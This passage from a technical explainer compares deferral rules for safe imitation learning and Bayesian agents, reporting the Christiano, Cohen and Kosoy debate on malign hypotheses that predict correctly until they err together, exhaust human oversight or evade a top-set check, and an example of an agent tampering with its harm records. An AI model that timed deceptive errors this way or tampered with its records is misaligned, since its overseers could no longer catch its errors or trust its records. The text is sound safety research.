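The limit on unlikely events is also uninformative at this scale, because it excludes nothing unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about 1 in 10^(2.7 × 10¹⁹). A cruder argument gives a tighter limit. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double an event's probability, so 32,768 steps can multiply it by at most 2^32,768, or about 10^9,864. A run must exceed about 10⁵⁰ steps before the theorem gives a useful limit in cases where the doubling argument does not. In a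 run of ordinary length, the guarantee that remains useful is that the imitator almost certainly avoids actions the demonstrator would never take.

The simulation was also easy in that the true hypothesis was in the set, w* was known, and no hypothesis was designed to mislead.

### What the guarantee assumes

Realizability is the main assumption. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person, and they leave approximate models to future work. The designer must also estimate w* to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating it. Researchers disagree about how small w* would be for a realistic set of hypotheses.

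The limit on unlikely events also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. A client who answers automated emails differently would violate this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the imitator's actions. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* notes that the guarantee does not cover harm from physical side effects of the computation.

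Unanimity among the most probable hypotheses is also hard to apply to neural networks, because nobody has a ranked list of every network that fits the data. A developer could train many networks and treat them as the top set, but networks trained in the same way may share the same errors. Commenters also raised this objection, and the reply conceded it, limiting the claim to idealized Bayesian reasoning. Training a single network to approximate the posterior average would not solve the problem either. Suwandi shows that if such a network has an average error of η, its error when a hypothesis of prior weight w is true can be on the order of η/w, so the approximation may be worst when the true hypothesis had a low prior.

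### Top-set unanimity and the posterior threshold can disagree

The posterior threshold depends on the total probability of the hypotheses that disagree, whereas top-set unanimity depends on whether any one of them is probable enough to be in the top set. Either rule can therefore be the more cautious one.

| Posterior | Top-set unanimity, α = 0.01 | Posterior threshold, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis at 0.5 recommends the action; 500 at 0.001 each oppose it | act | defer |
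| Hypotheses holding 0.98 recommend the action; one at 0.02 opposes it | defer | act |

In the first row, the most probable dissenting hypothesis has a ratio of 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. This is below α, so the top set contains only the leading hypothesis, and the system acts even though hypotheses with half the posterior probability oppose the action. In the second row, the dissenting hypothesis has a ratio of 0.02/1 = 0.02, which is high enough to veto the action.

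The first row does not contradict the guarantee. If one of the 500 dissenters is true, its weight is below α, and the guarantee does not cover hypotheses with so little weight. But if the posterior is right, the system has a 50% chance of making an error. As with a minimum weight, the result depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If the 500 dissenters were merged into one hypothesis, it would block the action, so the designer should choose α with the weight of a single dissenter in mind. Here, α = 0.0019 would let at least one dissenter into the set, which is enough to cause a deferral.

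For the hospital robot's five deterministic hypotheses, the ratios are 1, 0.375, 0.158, 0.040 and 0.01. With α = 0.05, the top set contains the first three, so the robot crosses the hose and defers at the lawn, as it does under the 95% threshold. With α = 0.01, the top set contains all five, so the robot defers at both the hose and the lawn.

### The earlier pessimistic agent

The imitator's use of a worst case comes from a reinforcement learning agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. That agent's hypotheses are models of the world instead of models of a demonstrator. It starts with the most probable world-model and adds others in order of probability until their combined posterior exceeds a parameter β. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

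β is therefore a cut-off on combined weight, unlike α. With β = 0.95, the agent's set in the first row of the table would include 451 of the 500 dissenters, and in the second row it would leave out the lone dissenter. In both cases, requiring agreement within this set would give the same decision as a threshold with δ = 0.05.

Agreement within the β set is nevertheless a stricter test than the matching threshold. If every model in the set agrees, their combined weight exceeds β, so a threshold with δ = 1 − β would also allow the action. But the threshold can allow some actions on which the set does not agree. In the robot example with β = 0.8, the set would first include the hypotheses with weights 0.5 and 0.3. Their sum is exactly 0.8, which does not exceed β, so the set would also include the hypothesis with weight 0.15. That hypothesis does not support crossing the lawn, so the set would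 not agree. A threshold with δ = 0.2 would let the robot cross, because support is 0.85.

Rewards range from 0 to 1, and Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent defers to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It also estimates the value of following the mentor, using a world-model and a mentor-model drawn at random from its posterior, and defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin.

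The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened, such as the robot leaving the hospital grounds. For each such event, consider a hypothesis that agrees with the true world-model until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Call its prior weight v. The probability that the agent never causes the event before the mentor has done so is at least

1 − (1 − β)/v.

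The proof uses the same argument about the inverse posterior. Until the event happens, the warning hypothesis and the true world-model make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The truth's posterior probably never falls far, so the warning's posterior doesn't either. If the warning's posterior stays above 1 − β, the warning must be in the set, because the models outside the set together hold less than 1 − β. Any plan that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either picks another plan or defers.

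Like Golden Handcuffs, this agent needs no list of dangers, but its hypotheses must include the relevant warning, so the event must be simple enough for those hypotheses to detect. β must also be extremely close to 1. For example, if the true world-model has a prior weight of one in a million and the warning is a thousand times less probable than that, 99% safety requires 1 − β = 10⁻¹¹.

Ebtekar and Cohen criticize this dependence on the complexity of the environment. In their Golden Handcuffs agent, the safety condition depends only on how complex the event is, because every surviving hypothesis has a variant with the warning attached and the agent averages over all these variants. The 2020 agent has to keep one particular warning in its set, and that warning is less probable if the true world is complicated.

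The 2020 paper also proves that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, while its probability of deferring approaches zero. It gives no bound for any finite number of steps.

A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. Someone observing the agent is certain to become 99% sure eventually that the choices did not come from a fair coin, which would be unlikely if the mentor were choosing. Seeking more reward is harmless in this example, but in general the theorem protects only against events that the mentor never causes, not those it causes rarely.

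Combining reward-seeking with imitation does not automatically solve this problem. Developers often train language models to earn reward while penalizing departures from a model that predicts a trusted person's behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty cannot reliably control an advanced agent if the predictive model is an ordinary Bayesian one. They propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Using the lowest probability that any top hypothesis gives an action follows this principle, because a single top hypothesis that gives the action zero probability stops the system from choosing it on its own.

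## What happens when the true hypothesis starts with a very low prior?

If the true hypothesis starts with a very low prior, an agent that uses a posterior threshold can take a harmful action because the action has support from 99.9% of the posterior weight. Requiring unanimity still prevents the harm, but the number of deferrals can grow in proportion to 1/w*, where w* is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule that reduces this number to about m/w*, where m is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that would lead to harm. Researchers disagree about whether m/w* is manageable or a 31-digit number.

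### Warnings, false alarms and harmful majorities

Suppose the hospital robot has often crossed metal plates and now reaches one that covers a drain. A hypothesis with a millionth of the posterior predicts that this plate will give way. Until somebody answers the robot's question, it cannot tell whether this is a true warning or a false alarm. Any rule that depends only on posterior weights must treat both cases the same way.

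If the weights are right, a robot that defers whenever a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million predicts an accident will ask, on average, 999,999 needless questions for each accident it prevents. The expected-cost rule favors deferring if an accident is more than a million times as bad as a question.

A low prior causes a different problem when some hypotheses match the truth in every ordinary situation but support a harmful action later. Suppose these harmful hypotheses start with a thousandth of the prior, the truth starts with a millionth, and the rest belongs to hypotheses that ordinary data eliminate. After that elimination, the harmful hypotheses hold 1,000/1,001 of the posterior, or 99.9%, so the ordinary data have made the system more confident in the harmful action.

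The table compares the criteria, assuming deterministic hypotheses and correct answers. In the last row, each harmful hypothesis has at least as much weight as the true hypothesis, and the harmful hypotheses all recommend the harmful action at the same time.

| Case | Unanimity | Posterior threshold, δ = 1% | Top-set unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warning with a millionth of the posterior | defers | acts and causes harm | defers if α is at most 10⁻⁶ |
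| False alarm with a millionth of the posterior | asks one needless question | acts correctly | asks one needless question if α is at most 10⁻⁶ |
| Harmful hypotheses outweigh the truth 1,000 to 1 | defers | acts and causes harm | defers if α is at most 1/1,001 |

### Christiano's example of N decisions

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which false alarms and harmful majorities occur together and look the same. There are N hypotheses about what a human would do, one true and the rest bad, and the system faces N decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis causes a false alarm about the correct action. Nobody knows in advance which decision is dangerous.

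With N = 4 and the danger at decision 3, the recommendations could be:

| Decision | Truth | Bad hypothesis 1 | Bad hypothesis 2 | Bad hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | stop | go | go |
| 2 | go | go | stop | go |
| 3 | stop | go | go | go |
| 4 | go | go | go | stop |

In every row, the hypotheses split three to one. A system that follows the majority is right three times and causes a catastrophe once. With 1,000 equally probable hypotheses and a 1% tolerance, it would act on every decision and be right 999 times out of 1,000, but its one error would be the catastrophe. If it deferred on a random 90% of decisions, it would still have about a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe.

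Christiano concluded that a safe system must ask the human about all N decisions. Michael Cohen, lead author of the imitation-learning paper that the post announced, replied that the decisions are not quite symmetrical, because earlier answers eliminate bad hypotheses. In the table, the answer to decision 3 leaves only the true hypothesis, so the system doesn't need to ask about decision 4. The worst case is therefore N − 1 deferrals, the same as the enumeration algorithm's limit. Cohen agreed that the conclusion stands. With equal priors, w* is 1/N, so the number of deferrals grows in proportion to 1/w* rather than to its logarithm.

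Christiano estimated that, for a realistic model of a person, w* is probably less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. In that case, 1/w* has at least about 30 trillion digits, and a limit that large would be useless.

Cohen thought the example was unrealistic for early learning. Many wrong hypotheses would fail together at first, as with the imitator's initial demonstrations, and the number of observations needed would grow only with the logarithm of 1/w*. This phase ends when every remaining rival can predict correctly and errs only on purpose. Cohen estimated that the true hypothesis's posterior is around w*/m by then.

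Christiano accepted that learning would be fast for a while but wanted a formal analysis of this step, because safety would depend on it. He also pointed out that the fast phase must end if there are any harmful hypotheses.

### Kosoy's rule

Kosoy's rule, sketched in the same discussion, uses m directly. It covers decisions between two actions when the hypotheses are deterministic. The designer needs a lower bound on w* and an upper bound on the harmful weight m, and discards every hypothesis below the lower bound. For simplicity, w* and m stand for these bounds here.

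At each decision, the system adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses on each side, without rescaling them:

1. If one action leads the other by more than m, take it.
2. If every surviving hypothesis recommends the same action, take it.
3. Otherwise, defer and eliminate the hypotheses that gave the wrong answer.

The harmful hypotheses can change an action's lead by at most m, so an action that leads by more than m would still lead if the designer could remove them all. If the hypotheses don't disagree, the true one also supports the action.

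Let W be the total surviving prior weight. When the system defers, the two sides differ by at most m, so the heavier side holds at most (W + m)/2. The answer eliminates one side, which cuts the excess of W over m by at least half. Once W is close to m, that argument no longer helps, but each deferral still removes at least one hypothesis of weight w* or more. Kosoy's rough limit on deferrals adds the two stages together:

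log(1/m) + m/w*.

For m = 10⁻³ and w* = 10⁻⁶, with logarithms to base 2, this gives 10 + 1,000, or about 1,010 deferrals. An exact count gives at most 1,019, compared with 999,999 under unanimity. After 20 deferrals, W is below 0.001001, so it can include at most 1,000 hypotheses. One of these is true, so at most 999 more deferrals can follow.

The rule works because it does not rescale the weights. In the earlier example, the harmful hypotheses hold 99.9% of the posterior, but their lead in prior weight is only 0.001 − 0.000001 = 0.000999, which is less than m, so the system defers. The tolerance for dissent shrinks as hypotheses disappear. It starts at just under 50%, falls to 25% when W is 0.002, and reaches zero when W is 0.001.

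The rule barely helps in Christiano's example because nearly all the hypotheses are harmful, which makes m close to 1 and m/w* close to N.

A tolerance of almost 50% also makes the rule a poor defence against hypotheses that are mistaken but not malicious. If the robot had started with only its five hypotheses about the hose, crossing would lead by 0.99 to 0.01, and the robot would crush the hose. Kosoy assumes that a predictor is safe if none of its hypotheses are harmful, and says that this assumption still needs a formal justification. The assumption fails whenever the majority is not malicious but doesn't account for a danger.

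A designer could address both problems by having the system act only if the dissenting weight is at most δ(W − m). At least 1 − δ of the harmless hypotheses' weight would then support each action the system takes. With δ = 1% and the same m and w*, the system would defer at most about 2,000 times. It could still overlook an honest warning with weight less than δ.

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's rule settles the number of deferrals for a human whose answers are deterministic. If the human sometimes acts at random, a harmful hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. Christiano expected the limit on deferrals to then grow to about (m/w*)², which is a million for the same numbers.

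The computation required is a further obstacle. Efficient learning methods tend to find one good hypothesis and run only that, but a system checking for disagreement might have to run m/w* hypotheses at every decision. Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm can probably consider several plausible hypotheses, since a harmful hypothesis must itself be an efficient algorithm that distinguishes its own predictions from the truth. Christiano answered that nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, and that a harmful hypothesis has an easier task because it may need to consider only a short list.

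Christiano also questioned whether waiting is safe if many systems meet the same kind of disagreement and stop at once. Kosoy suggested starting with a single AI project that works out how to organize the rest, instead of applying such a rule to trillions of robots.

### How large is m/w*?

The Golden Handcuffs agent's prior is a simplicity prior, which favours shorter programs. Under such a prior, a harmful hypothesis that takes 10 fewer bits to describe than the true one has about 1,000 times the true one's prior weight. With a 30-bit difference, the ratio is about a billion, and with 100 bits it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one question per second, 2¹⁰⁰ deferrals would take about 4 × 10²² years.

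Christiano gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more between the priors of the harmful and intended models, which corresponds to a difference of at least 100 bits in length. A realistic model of a person might take a trillion bits, so 100 bits would be one part in ten billion. Christiano would find it surprising if the shortest harmful and intended models were so close in length.

Cohen's best guess was that the true hypothesis is simpler than a harmful one. A harmful hypothesis has to compute the correct prediction and also determine when and how to depart from it, so the part that computes the correct prediction should be simpler than the whole. If every harmful hypothesis were the true program plus an exception, an exception of b bits would make the hypothesis's weight 2ᵇ times smaller than the truth's. In a code where each exception marks its own end, all these hypotheses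 together would weigh no more than the truth, so m/w* would be at most 1.

Christiano replied that part of a program's computation can take longer to describe than the program itself, because a short program can generate a much longer one and run it. If a person can be compressed in this way, a harmful hypothesis could use the short form while the intended model spells out the long one. Christiano thought it needed to be proved that the intended model could use the short form too. If it always could, the simplest hypothesis that fit the data would be safe, and no special rule would be necessary. Cohen expected this to be true, but was working on safeguards in case it was not.

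In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) rejects a similar argument, that a hypothesis containing a goal-seeking agent must be more complex than one that simply models the world. Demski calls it "exactly wrong" because nobody knows how to establish such a lower bound on complexity.

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains an argument that harmful hypotheses could be simpler than the true one. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, a simplicity prior over all computer programs. A program could predict a person by simulating our universe and locating the person in it. But another universe might have simpler laws and contain beings who simulate ours. It might then take fewer bits to simulate that universe and find the person inside its simulation. Those beings could alter their simulation to change the predictions, and so influence what happens here.

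Kosoy at first doubted that this could produce a large ratio, because the simulation would have to make our laws of physics easier to describe. Christiano's objections changed Kosoy's mind. A hypothesis must also include a bridge rule, which specifies which part of the universe produces the system's observations. Picking out one computer on one planet can take many bits. Beings who simulate only important decision-makers have already narrowed the candidates, so the simulation hypothesis can have a shorter bridge rule.

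Kosoy then proposed a prior that would remove this advantage:

1. Draw a program for the laws of physics from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number of states from a distribution with a high average.
3. Build a simple machine with that many states and random transitions between them.
4. Feed the output of the physics program into the machine, which converts it into observations.

The machine serves as the bridge rule. Its size is set separately from the length of the physics program, so a hypothesis gains little from needing only a short bridge rule.

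Christiano had considered something similar and found a problem. A very simple "physics" could run every possible program, leaving the bridge rule to select the output of one. Kosoy answered that this selection would be too improbable. To pick out a program of 10 bits, a machine with 1,000 states would need a specific arrangement of about 10 of them, which has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰. Writing those 10 bits into the physics program lowers the probability by a factor of only about 1,000.

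This did not persuade Christiano that the approach was safe, because an attacker could exploit any other flaw in the prior. Kosoy expected most flaws to affect m and w* alike. If a prior favours a certain kind of universe, attackers who evolved in such universes will tend to share that bias and target similar ones. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that aims to do without bridge rules. Kosoy, who discusses the theory in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), expects harmful hypotheses to remain under it, but without an astronomical advantage.

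Later writers have continued the argument without agreeing on a figure. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, argues that the worry does not depend on the Solomonoff prior. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, quotes a calculation by Wei Dai in which a civilization runs a trillion simulations of our planet. If each one is about as simple to specify as the real planet, together they have about a trillion times its weight. Dai assumes that advanced civilizations are fairly likely to run such simulations.

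Wyeth reduces the question to whether the attackers' laws of physics take more bits to describe than a pointer to our planet. The attackers' universe must also produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must want to influence other universes. Wyeth adds that the attackers' hypothesis loses weight each time they could have intervened but didn't. This happens slowly, so fear of an intervention might affect a system for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not harmful in practice.

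These arguments concern an ideal learner that considers every program, and none of them gives a value of m/w* for an existing system. A 10-bit difference in program length separates 1,000 deferrals from a million, so a rough estimate of that length would be too imprecise to set m and w*.

### Would harmful hypotheses err at the same moment?

The number of deferrals depends on how many separate times the hypotheses disagree, so a large m/w* does not always mean many deferrals. Cohen pointed out that a single harmful hypothesis with a thousand times the weight of the true one still takes only one answer to eliminate.

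Christiano replied that one short harmful hypothesis implies many others. If it is 100 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, a designer could fill those 100 bits in about 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Every version would be at least as simple as the true hypothesis. Versions that differ only in meaningless bits would err together, so one answer would remove them all. But if the extra bits specify when to err, each version could require its own answer.

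Cohen expected many harmful hypotheses to err at the same moments, because some decisions affect the world much more than others. Spreading out their errors would wear down the human's patience, but a hypothesis that erred early to help the others would gain nothing itself. Christiano compared the situation to firms choosing where to sell. A moment when the system is almost certain to ask the human is a poor time to err, just as a country that attracts every firm stops being a good market.

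Christiano also gave an argument that does not depend on how the hypotheses coordinate. Suppose a system can ask a billion questions and faces two billion capable harmful hypotheses. The system must have at most a 50% chance of asking at one or more of the two billion best moments to err. The expected gain from erring at such a moment is at least half the gain available at the least attractive of the two billion.

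Cohen answered that the system need not ration its questions in advance, because any error triggers a question as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set. The remaining danger is that the operators tire of answering and relax the criterion. Cohen cared about the long-run share of decisions that need a human, so counted a long delay before the next error as a success.

Cohen's argument holds if a human is always available, while Christiano's applies if the questions can run out and the system keeps acting afterwards. A system that stopped acting when the questions ran out would still be safe but no longer useful.

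Cohen's argument depends on the true hypothesis staying in the top set. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that harmful hypotheses might make no errors until the true one had dropped out, and then err together. Cohen again answered that α should be set low enough to prevent this.

### When approved actions add up to harm

An early version of the idea assumed that it is safe to follow any harmless hypothesis at any given moment. Kosoy called this cheating, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a harmless hypothesis.

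Suppose a hospital's oxygen supply has 100 valves, and at least one must stay open. The robot has 100 equally probable hypotheses about the maintenance schedule. Under each hypothesis, the schedule leaves a different valve open and shuts the other 99, so every schedule is safe. For each valve, 99% of the posterior supports shutting it. With a 1% tolerance, the robot shuts all 100 valves and cuts off the oxygen. Kosoy's rule with m = 0.001 gives the same result, because shutting each valve has 98 percentage points more support than leaving it open.

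Under unanimity, the robot asks about each valve because one hypothesis disagrees with the rest. It may need up to 99 answers, but each action it takes, and the whole series, matches the true schedule. The same holds for top-set unanimity as long as the true hypothesis stays in the top set. For hypotheses that give probabilities, Cohen and colleagues address the problem with a limit on unlikely events that applies to whole sequences of events.

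Kosoy suggested replacing the assumption about single actions with the assumption that any dangerous strategy takes many bits to describe, even given a full description of the human. Such a strategy would then have a low weight under a simplicity prior. The new assumption is demanding, because "shut every valve" in the valve example takes very few bits to describe.

Small increases in risk can also compound. Christiano was interested in systems that combine the work of many simulated people, and asked how many deferrals it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe to at most 1 + ε times what it would be with the human in charge. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the probability of an outcome by 1.01, that probability rises about 21,000-fold. At 1.001 per step, it rises about 2.7-fold. A system with N parts may therefore need ε to be around 1/N. Christiano expected the number of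 deferrals to grow at least in proportion to 1/ε. Cohen doubted that any method could do better, but had not proved it.

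## How much does each criterion depend on the choice of prior?

The prior affects unanimity only by determining which hypotheses have nonzero weight. A posterior threshold also depends on the size of each weight, and data can increase that sensitivity. In one example, moving 0.1% of the prior to a single hypothesis raises dissent from 1% to 50.5%. Designers can guard against a badly chosen prior by requiring agreement under several priors, or by replacing the weights with an assumption about how many models are safe. Both remedies make the system defer more often.

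### What unanimity takes from the prior

Two designers who list the same hypotheses but weight them differently will get the same decisions from unanimity. The decisions do depend on which hypotheses they list. Adding a hypothesis can lower coverage but never raise it, because every situation in which the version space was already split stays split. A designer who includes every possible rule gets a system that never acts in new situations.

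A posterior threshold can permit action even when every rule is admitted, but only because of the prior weights. If all rules have equal weight and there are two possible actions, each action has exactly half the posterior in every new situation, so the system always defers there under the threshold too. If the weights favor rules that treat similar situations alike, the system may act. Its choice in a new situation then comes from that preference, because past data cannot distinguish between rules that differ only in new situations.

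Leaving out the true hypothesis is worse than adding too many false ones. If the designer of the hospital robot had not thought of "the wheels would break nothing", the other four hypotheses would unanimously support driving over the oxygen hose, and the robot would crush it without asking. In other cases, an answer from the staff might contradict every hypothesis and leave the version space empty, so the designer would at least know that something is missing.

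### Misspecification can make a posterior confident

That warning is rare with probabilistic hypotheses, because the posterior weights still add up to one when every hypothesis is false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the case where observations are drawn independently from one distribution that is not among the hypotheses. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy to the true distribution. Relative entropy here is the average extra log loss from predicting with a hypothesis instead of the true distribution.

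Suppose the staff send the robot across wet grass on half of its trips. Under hypothesis A, they do so 60% of the time, and a certain metal plate will hold the robot's weight. Under hypothesis B, they do so 30% of the time, and the plate will give way. Both hypotheses are wrong about the grass. After 100 trips, 50 of them across the grass, the data are (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 794, times as likely under A as under B. If the two started with equal weight, A now has 99.9% of the posterior. With a 99% threshold, the robot can drive onto the plate without deferring, although none of the data concerned plates.

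In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, Corani and Antonucci (2012) combined simple classifiers on 40 datasets, either by a plain average or by weighting each classifier by its posterior probability. The posterior-weighted version was less accurate, and its Brier loss, a squared error on the probability given to the right class, was about 3% higher on average. They attribute this partly to the posterior's tendency to concentrate on one model when none of the models is true.

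### Choices that change the weights

A simplicity prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. This choice can change a decision. If a different language shortened "the wheels would break nothing" by three bits relative to the robot's other hypotheses, its weight would grow eightfold before rescaling, from 0.01 to 0.08. Its posterior would be 0.08/1.07, or 7.5%. Under the 95% threshold, the robot would then defer at the hose instead of crossing it as before.

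Equal weights are no more neutral, because they depend on how the designer divides the possibilities. With five equally weighted hypotheses, the one that opposes crossing the hose has 20% of the posterior. If the designer replaces each of the other four with 25 slightly different versions and weights them all equally, the opposing hypothesis has only 1/101 of the posterior, and even a 99% threshold lets the robot cross. The extra versions don't affect unanimity. If the versions instead share the original hypothesis's weight, the split affects only top-set unanimity.

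The designer must also set α, the cut-off for entering the top set, without knowing w*. Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of top set to check for harm. They show that if α is low enough, the true probability of harm is unlikely ever to exceed the highest probability predicted by any hypothesis in the set. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, α must be less than w*/100.

Suppose a designer estimates w* at 10⁻⁶ and sets α to 10⁻⁹, which should give 99.9% safety. If w* is really 10⁻⁹, the guarantee disappears. Setting α to 10⁻¹² would restore it, but would also raise Cohen and colleagues' limit on deferrals a billionfold, because that limit contains a factor of 1/α³. A designer who wants a posterior threshold to rule out errors has the same difficulty, since δ must be below w*.

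Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no top set. It uses each hypothesis's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm that the hypothesis predicts. The true probability of harm is at most the largest of these products divided by both w* and the permitted chance of failure. With w* = 10⁻⁶ and a 1% chance of failure, the largest product is multiplied by 100 million. A hypothesis with a posterior of 0.001 that predicts certain harm then makes the bound at least 100,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

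### When initial data reduce the dependence

Data can overcome a bad prior quickly if the hypotheses disagree about those data. Suppose the staff cross wet grass on two thirds of their trips, and under a rival hypothesis they would cross it on one third. Each crossing doubles the odds in favor of the true hypothesis and each detour halves them, so the odds double about once every three trips. If the rival starts with a million times the weight, the two have equal weight after about 60 trips.

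Bengio and colleagues prove that if observations are drawn independently from one distribution, the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 whatever positive prior weight it had. The set of hypotheses must be countable, and no two may give the same distribution. Without independence, the posterior of the true hypothesis need not approach 1.

Having a human take every action at first helps only if many false hypotheses soon make wrong predictions. If one of a million equally weighted hypotheses is true and each false one errs at a different step, 1,000 demonstrations raise the true hypothesis's weight only from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,000.

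Some pairs of hypotheses keep their prior odds no matter how much data arrives. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the system's records show harm. While the records are accurate, the two make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change. A small enough α will probably keep both in the top set during that time. If the records ever fail, the new data will wrongly favor the second hypothesis, because the data come from the records. If the first hypothesis counts tampering with the records as harm, the system can avoid tampering the first time the chance arises.

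### A sensitivity calculation

Falsifying most of the prior can make a posterior threshold more sensitive to the weights of the remaining hypotheses. Suppose the data have falsified hypotheses holding 99.9% of the prior weight, leaving 0.001. Hypotheses with 1% of that surviving weight, or 0.00001 of the original prior, oppose an action. A 95% threshold lets the system act.

Now suppose the designer had moved 0.1% of the original prior from hypotheses that the data later falsified to one of the surviving dissenters. The dissenting weight would be 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101 and the total surviving weight 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Dissent would be

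0.00101/0.002 = 50.5%.

The same data would then lead to deferral. In general, if dissent starts at s and the designer moves an amount ε in this way, dissent becomes (sW + ε)/(W + ε).

| Surviving prior weight W | Dissent before | Dissent after moving 0.1% of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 10.0% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 99.9% |

Before any data arrive, moving the same 0.1% of the prior from a supporter to a dissenter raises dissent only from 1% to 1.1%. The effect grows as data arrive because rescaling magnifies the weight that remains. In the third row, moving 0.0042% of the prior is enough to push dissent above a 5% tolerance.

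The change doesn't affect unanimity, which requires deferral both before and after it. It would matter only if the dissenter had started with a weight of exactly zero, because then any positive weight could turn an action into a deferral. Kosoy's rule also avoids the magnification because it compares weights without rescaling them. Under that rule, moving 0.1% of the prior from falsified hypotheses changes an action's lead by at most 0.1 percentage points.

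### Requiring agreement under several priors

A designer who cannot defend a single prior can use a set of them. Statisticians call this robust Bayesian analysis, and philosophers call it imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have a complete set of probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule.

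The economist Truman Bewley proposed a decision rule of this kind in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). Under his rule, a person keeps to the status quo unless an alternative has a higher expected value under every prior in the set. If deferral is the status quo, the system acts only when acting has a higher expected value than deferring under every prior.

Suppose an error is 100 times as bad as a deferral, so the system should tolerate up to 1% dissent. Three priors lead to posterior dissent of 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%. The average is below 1%, but under Bewley's rule the system defers because dissent under the third prior exceeds 1%.

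Someone who keeps to the status quo can miss a guaranteed profit when decisions come in sequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Adam Elga in which someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Bewley's rule lets them refuse each bet on its own, since each has an expected loss under some prior, but taking both would guarantee a profit of 5. Other philosophers have replied that some decision rules for sets of priors forbid refusing both bets, and that a rule that permits it can still be reasonable.

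#### Every possible prior gives back unanimity

The most cautious designer would require support of at least 1 − δ under every prior that gives each hypothesis a positive weight. For deterministic hypotheses, this is the same as unanimity, whatever δ below 1 the designer picks:

1. If every hypothesis in the version space recommends action a, its support is 1 under every prior, so the system acts.
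2. If some surviving hypothesis g disagrees, choose a prior that gives g a weight above δ.
3. The data have not eliminated g, and rescaling can only raise the weight of a survivor, so the posterior of g is also above δ.
4. Support for a is therefore below 1 − δ under that prior, and the system defers.

The proof also works for smaller sets of priors, as long as each hypothesis has a probability above δ under at least one of them. With δ = 1%, a single prior can give at most 99 hypotheses more than 1% each, so covering a million hypotheses would take at least 10,102 priors. A designer who uses only a few priors gets a criterion between a posterior threshold and unanimity.

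With probabilistic hypotheses, allowing every prior prevents learning. If the prior probability of a hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1, so can its posterior, unless the evidence refutes it or its rivals outright. Philosophers call this belief inertia. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) reports the same objection from machine learning. Deterministic hypotheses avoid the problem because a wrong prediction rules them out under every prior.

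One suggested remedy, discarding priors under which the data were extremely improbable, would not remove a dissenter's veto here. For deterministic hypotheses, the probability of the observed answers under a prior is W, the total weight that prior gives to the surviving hypotheses. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on a surviving dissenter has a W close to 1, so it would be among the last discarded.

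#### Classifiers that detect dependence on the prior

Corani and Antonucci restore learning by setting a minimum weight of 0.01 for every model. With ten models, each prior weight can range from 0.01 to 0.91. One model can therefore start with at most 91 times the weight of another, so evidence stronger than 91 to 1 outweighs any prior in the set. The minimum would not help the hospital robot at the hose, because its five hypotheses fit the data equally well and the dissenting hypothesis could still hold up to 96% of the weight.

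Their classifier gives a single answer if one class is more probable than every other class under all the priors. Otherwise, it returns all the classes that no other class beats in this way. On average over the 40 datasets, it gave a single answer in 94% of cases. The ordinary classifier with one prior was right in 83% of those cases, but in only 52% of the remaining cases, where the answer depended on the prior. For those remaining cases, their classifier returned an average of 2.3 classes, which included the right one 90% of the time. Larger datasets tended to contain fewer cases where the answer depended on the prior.

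Dependence on the prior was a useful signal of when to defer. How strongly the classifier depended on the prior also varied with how it used its weights. When Corani and Antonucci replaced the posterior probabilities with much more even weights based on the logarithms of those probabilities, the share of single answers rose to 99%.

### A prior that is wrong by a limited factor

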